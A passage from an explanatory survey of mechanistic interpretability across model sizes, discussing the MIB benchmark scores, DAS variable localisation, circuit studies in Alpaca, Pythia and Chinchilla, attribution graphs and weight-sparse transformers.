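|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 | 91 | 78 | 100 |
| Masked neurons | 66 | 73 | 60 | 99 |
| Masked principal components | 53 | 74 | 54 | 100 |
| Masked SAE features | 58 | 65 | – | – |
| Full vector | 46 | 68 | 49 | 99 |

Even a perfect method would score below 100% on average across layers, because the variable, the correct option's position, exists only in some of them. No activation can encode this position before the network computes which option is correct. After the network retrieves that option's letter, swapping the position no longer changes the output.

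The variable also moves between tokens. In Gemma, Mueller and colleagues found the position variable at the letter of the correct option in the middle layers and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. They tested both tokens in every layer and kept the higher score.

An average therefore depends on both how well a method isolates the variable and how many layers contain it. DAS's actual average of 77% could come from scoring 91% in 22 of Llama's 32 layers and 46% in the other ten, or from scoring 77% in every layer. The second result would be worse for anyone who needs one reliable place to intervene. The best-layer score avoids this problem but tends to be slightly too high, since the highest of 32 scores is likely to include some luck, especially with only 50 test questions.

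The two scores also rank the methods differently. In Qwen, every method, even swapping the whole vector, works almost perfectly at its best layer, probably because the chosen activation there contributes little to the answer besides the position. DAS does far better on average because it can still separate the position from other information in layers where the two are mixed. Someone who only wants to change the variable may not need DAS if they can find the right layer.

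The choice of counterfactual affects where a variable seems to be. For the variable representing a city's country in Gemma, DAS did well in layers 18 and 19 when the counterfactual prompt asked about another fact, such as the continent. When the counterfactual was a Wikipedia sentence that only mentioned the city, scores were generally lower, and the useful signal was at the city's name in the middle layers.

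A high score in a later layer can also come from a value computed from the variable rather than the variable itself. Mueller and colleagues at first seemed to find the carry in Llama's middle layers, at the last token. They had used pairs such as 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, for which swapping the carry has the same effect as swapping the answer's tens digit. Random pairs can separate the two effects: replacing the carry in 17 + 25 with the one from 30 + 47 should give 32, while replacing the tens digit should give 72. The apparent carry failed completely on random pairs, so those layers probably held the tens digit.

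### Following a variable through Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) traced a variable in more detail in Alpaca, an instruction-following model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers. Given a price range and an amount, the model had to say "yes" if the amount was in the range and "no" otherwise. It was right 85% of the time.

They compared four algorithms that all solve the task, using a version of DAS that also learns how many directions a variable needs. The last column shows roughly what a random choice of directions would score:

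| What the model is supposed to represent | Highest IIA | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 90% | 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | 50% |
| The midpoint of the range | 70% | 60% |
| The range as a single unit | 72% | 60% |

All four algorithms give the same answers, but the first two fit much better. These two are also compatible, since the second only adds a variable to the first.

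The checks against the limits were easiest to find around layer 10, one or two tokens after the amount. Scores dropped over the next four tokens, and then the checks reappeared at the last token in later layers. Wu and colleagues infer that the model computes the checks early and copies them to the last token before it answers. An analyst who searched only the tokens in between could have concluded that Alpaca doesn't use these checks. The study covered seven of the 32 layers, so the exact layer where the checks appear is uncertain.

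The directions also worked on prompts unlike those used to find them, reaching 95% with a new price range and 83% after irrelevant text. They still reached 83% when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead, but they did worse at the last token near the end of the network, where the activation probably already contains the word the model is about to produce. A variable that works with both kinds of answer must come from before that point.

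In a network with 7 billion random weights, the same search reached 69%, compared with 66% for always giving the most common answer, and its score fell to zero in every robustness check. Wu and colleagues expect very large models to be more prone to such accidental matches. A wider activation vector gives the search more directions to choose from, so random-network controls and tests on new kinds of prompt become more important as models grow.

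### Comparing models of different sizes in MIB

For circuits, *MIB* allows a rough comparison across sizes. The table gives the CMD of circuits found with EAP-IG-inputs, where zero is best and random scores give about 0.7:

| Model | IOI | Multiple choice | ARC easy | ARC challenge | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (117 million weights) | 0.03 | – | – | – | – |
| Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion) | 0.02 | 0.08 | – | – | – |
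| Gemma-2 (2 billion) | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1 (8 billion) | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

On IOI, the largest model has the best score, so there is no sign that circuits become less faithful with size. On multiple choice and the easy ARC questions, Llama does worse than the smaller models. Llama's scores range from 0.00 to 0.22 across tasks, far more than the four models' scores vary on IOI, so in these results the task matters more than the model's size.

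Difficulty alone can't explain Llama's CMD of 0.22 on the harder ARC questions, because its CMD is 0.14 even on multiple-choice questions that state the answer in the prompt. *MIB* tests no other model on the harder ARC questions, so we can't tell whether a smaller model would have a better or worse circuit.

Accuracy is another possible cause. Faithfulness is calculated by dividing by the network's own response, so the same absolute error counts for more when the model is unsure. In the one fairly close comparison available, Gemma gets 79% of the easy ARC questions right and Llama gets 79% of the harder ones right, but Gemma's CMD is 0.04 and Llama's is 0.22. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't explain the difference, although the two models could still differ in how confident they are.

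Tokenisation limits the comparison further. Gemma and Qwen split numbers into digits, so Mueller and colleagues left them out of the arithmetic results, and Llama's nearly perfect score there cannot be compared with a smaller model's. The four models also come from four developers, who trained them on different data, so size is only one of many differences between them.

The most serious problem is that *MIB* measures circuit size as a share of the network. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections and Llama about 1.6 million, so a circuit with 1% of the connections has 320 in GPT-2 small and 16,000 in Llama. A circuit could grow fifty-fold from the smallest model to the largest without affecting the CMD. People who want to read a circuit care about the number of connections, so a low CMD for Llama does not mean that anyone could read its circuit.

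### The same algorithm in larger circuits

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, avoided many of these confounds by studying a single family, the Pythia models, which share their training data and general design but differ in size. They looked for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights on IOI, Greater-Than, subject–verb agreement, and continuing "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with a pronoun. All but the smallest model performed similarly on these tasks by the end of training.

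For each model, Tigges and colleagues used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance. Every successful search met this same minimum standard of faithfulness, so the study can't show whether faithfulness falls with scale. Any extra complexity in a larger model had to show up as a larger circuit, because the search added connections until the circuit met the standard.

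Larger models tended to have larger circuits on all four tasks. The correlation between a model's size and the number of components in its circuit was 0.9 for Greater-Than, 0.72 for both IOI and subject–verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. These figures are based on only six Pythia model sizes, so a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the Greater-Than correlation does. The component counts are also averages over all of training, including early stages when the models couldn't yet do the tasks and the circuits meant little.

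A circuit can have more components in a larger network yet make up a smaller share of it. The 70-million-weight model has 54 attention heads and MLP blocks, and the 2.8-billion-weight model has 1,056. If a circuit grew from 20 components in the smaller model to 100 in the larger one, its share would fall from 37% to 9%. *MIB* would treat this as an improvement, even though the explanation would be five times as long.

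The algorithm for IOI seemed to stay the same as models got larger and trained for longer. Tigges and colleagues found three steps in the smallest model that could do the task, which has 160 million weights. Some heads detect the repeated name, S-inhibition heads pass this information on, and a last group produces the right name or suppresses the wrong one. They measured each step's importance by comparing the effect of ablating its heads with that of ablating everything that could influence the next step. The heads in the last step accounted for more than 70% of the effect, and those in the earlier steps generally for more than half. These results held in the larger models and through the rest of training.

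"The same algorithm" here means the same roles, which different heads may fill. In the 160-million-weight model, one name-mover head took on its role after 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly lost it after 30 billion. Other heads took over, and performance hardly changed. Some details varied with size. The larger models had heads that specialise in detecting duplicate tokens, which the 160-million-weight model did not use. A step could leave up to half of the effect unexplained, so models of different sizes may also differ in ways these measurements miss.

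The result may not extend to other model families. Heads that suppress repeated words help Pythia with IOI, but they make GPT-2 small worse at it. Sun and Toneva compared mechanisms and also found high similarity within the Pythia family but little between Pythia and GPT-2. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which small models can't do, may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

### Why some methods stop working at scale

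On the larger models in *MIB*, exact patching and optimal ablation took too long, and uniform gradient sampling needed too much memory.

Exact patching takes much longer on a larger network because there are more connections to test and each run requires more computation. The number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components, since almost every component can send a signal to every later one. Llama has about seven times as many components as GPT-2 small, and so about 50 times as many connections. It also has about 68 times as many weights, so each run takes about 68 times as much computation. The whole search therefore takes about 50 × 68, or 3,400, times as much computation. A search that took an hour on GPT-2 small would take about 20 weeks on Llama.

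Optimal ablation replaces each component's activation with a fixed value chosen to do as little harm as possible. Finding each value takes a separate run of up to 1,000 gradient descent steps. Mueller and colleagues simplified the method by learning the values before searching for the circuit instead of during the search, but it was still too slow for Gemma and Llama. Uniform gradient sampling ran out of memory because it adjusts all the connections together using gradient descent, which has to store intermediate results for its backward pass.

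EAP-IG needs only a few runs per prompt, but a large study using it can still require a lot of computation. Tigges and colleagues would have needed about 3,700 searches to cover every combination of 154 stages of training, six models and four tasks. They left out the Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion weights to save computation.

The bottleneck is different for DAS, which in its original form requires the analyst to choose how many directions a variable may occupy. A vector of 4,096 numbers allows thousands of choices. The version that Wu and colleagues used on Alpaca learns this number during training, and successful searches used 5–10% of the available directions. This version also learns a full rotation of the vector, which is a table of 4,096 × 4,096, or 16.8 million, numbers. The same table for GPT-2 small would have about 590,000.

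On large models, researchers have to rely on estimates they can't check connection by connection. They can still test a finished circuit, because ablating everything outside it takes only one run per prompt, however many connections there are. Controls are a greater problem, because some statistical tests compare one result with those from 100 random networks, which requires repeating the whole analysis 100 times.

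### Studies of larger models

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, almost nine times as many as the largest model in *MIB*. They chose multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, partly because smaller Chinchilla models couldn't answer them by letter. The 70-billion-weight model got 68% right, while the 7-billion-weight one got 26%, barely above chance. The smaller model reached 32% when it could choose the text of an answer instead of its letter.

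The team first calculated how much each head and MLP block directly raises the score of the correct letter. This takes only one run per prompt, because the final scores are a sum of contributions from all the components, apart from a scaling factor. Out of 5,200 components, 45 accounted for 80% of the positive contributions. The team then copied the activations of all 45 from one prompt into a run on another prompt with a different correct letter. The model mostly switched to the first prompt's letter, which recovered most of its usual performance.

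Copying the activations of the 45 components into another run shows that they carry the answer at the point of copying, but not how Chinchilla arrived at it. Lieberum and colleagues traced part of that path to heads that collect information from the text of the correct option, but they deliberately left out how the model determines which option is correct. They also found that the two components with the largest direct contributions had a much smaller total effect when patched alone. They had no satisfying explanation for this, but suspected that backup components might be distorting some of the results.

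The team also tried to work out what the most important heads represent. These "correct letter" heads look back at the list of options and copy the right letter. On ordinary questions, three dimensions were enough to describe how a head finds it. The hypothesis was that these dimensions encode "the Nth item in a list", which should work for any labels:

| Change to the questions | Result |
|---|---|
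| Different punctuation between options | The explanation still works |
| No introductory sentence | The explanation still works |
| Random letters instead of A to D | It recovers a third to half of the loss |
| Numbers instead of letters | The model does badly, and these heads seem to contribute nothing |

The explanation is therefore only partly right. The dimensions seem to encode both order in general and something specific to the letters A to D. In Llama, DAS found a position variable that usually worked across different letters. The two studies used different models and methods, so it is unclear whether Llama has a more general mechanism or DAS is better at isolating one.

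The Chinchilla study also shows that ability depends only loosely on size. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the smaller models failed because multiple-choice questions were rare in their training data. *MIB*'s results fit this idea, since Qwen, with half a billion weights, correctly answers all of the benchmark's simple multiple-choice questions.

### Explaining one prompt at a time

Willison's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes two papers that Anthropic published in 2025 on attribution graphs, which trace the intermediate steps from a particular prompt to the model's response. In one of them, Anthropic applies the graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and reports that the same prompt in three languages activates similar circuits.

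Each graph explains one prompt, and there is no equivalent of a CMD for the whole model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the graphs gave Anthropic's researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The researchers chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so this rate can't be compared with a faithfulness score. The graphs are also drawn on a substitute network, in which more readable features replace the MLP blocks, so a graph can describe the substitute correctly and still be wrong about Claude.

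### Training networks that are easier to explain

Another response to scale is to change the network. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, which leaves each component with few connections. Across a set of simple tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient, which many circuits in ordinary networks are not.

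A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), applied the idea to single weights. It found that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models, and far fewer in ordinary ones. It also counts zero weights as interpretable, which is accurate because they do nothing, but makes the total look better. One of the ordinary models compared was Pythia with 70 million weights, which is smaller than GPT-2 small.

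These results concern networks trained to be readable. To apply them to an existing model, the OpenAI researchers train a sparse model alongside it, with linear maps called bridges that translate between the two at each layer. The two models must still predict text well when a run switches back and forth between them. An explanation of the sparse model then applies to the original only as far as the bridges are accurate.

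### The distance to the strongest models

*MIB*'s four ordinary language models date from 2024 or earlier, and the largest, Llama-3.1 8B, has 8 billion weights. Kimi K2, an open model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion, 125 times as many as Llama-3.1 8B and 14 times as many as Chinchilla. It also uses only a small part of its weights for each token, and which part varies by token. None of *MIB*'s models works this way, so anyone building a benchmark for such a network would have to decide how to treat components that are inactive on one prompt but active on its counterfactual.

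For the strongest models at the end of 2026, the distance is hard to quantify because their developers generally don't publish their size, and outsiders can't run interventions without access to the weights. Barez and colleagues warn of an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it, and say it may widen as models grow. The benchmarks can't measure that gap yet. They show that faithful circuits for simple tasks exist in models with up to 8 billion weights, and that some roles recur across sizes within a family. But researchers can't use small models to study an ability that only large ones have. In 2023, researchers studying how a Chinchilla model picks the right letter had to use the 70-billion-weight version, because the smaller ones had no such mechanism.
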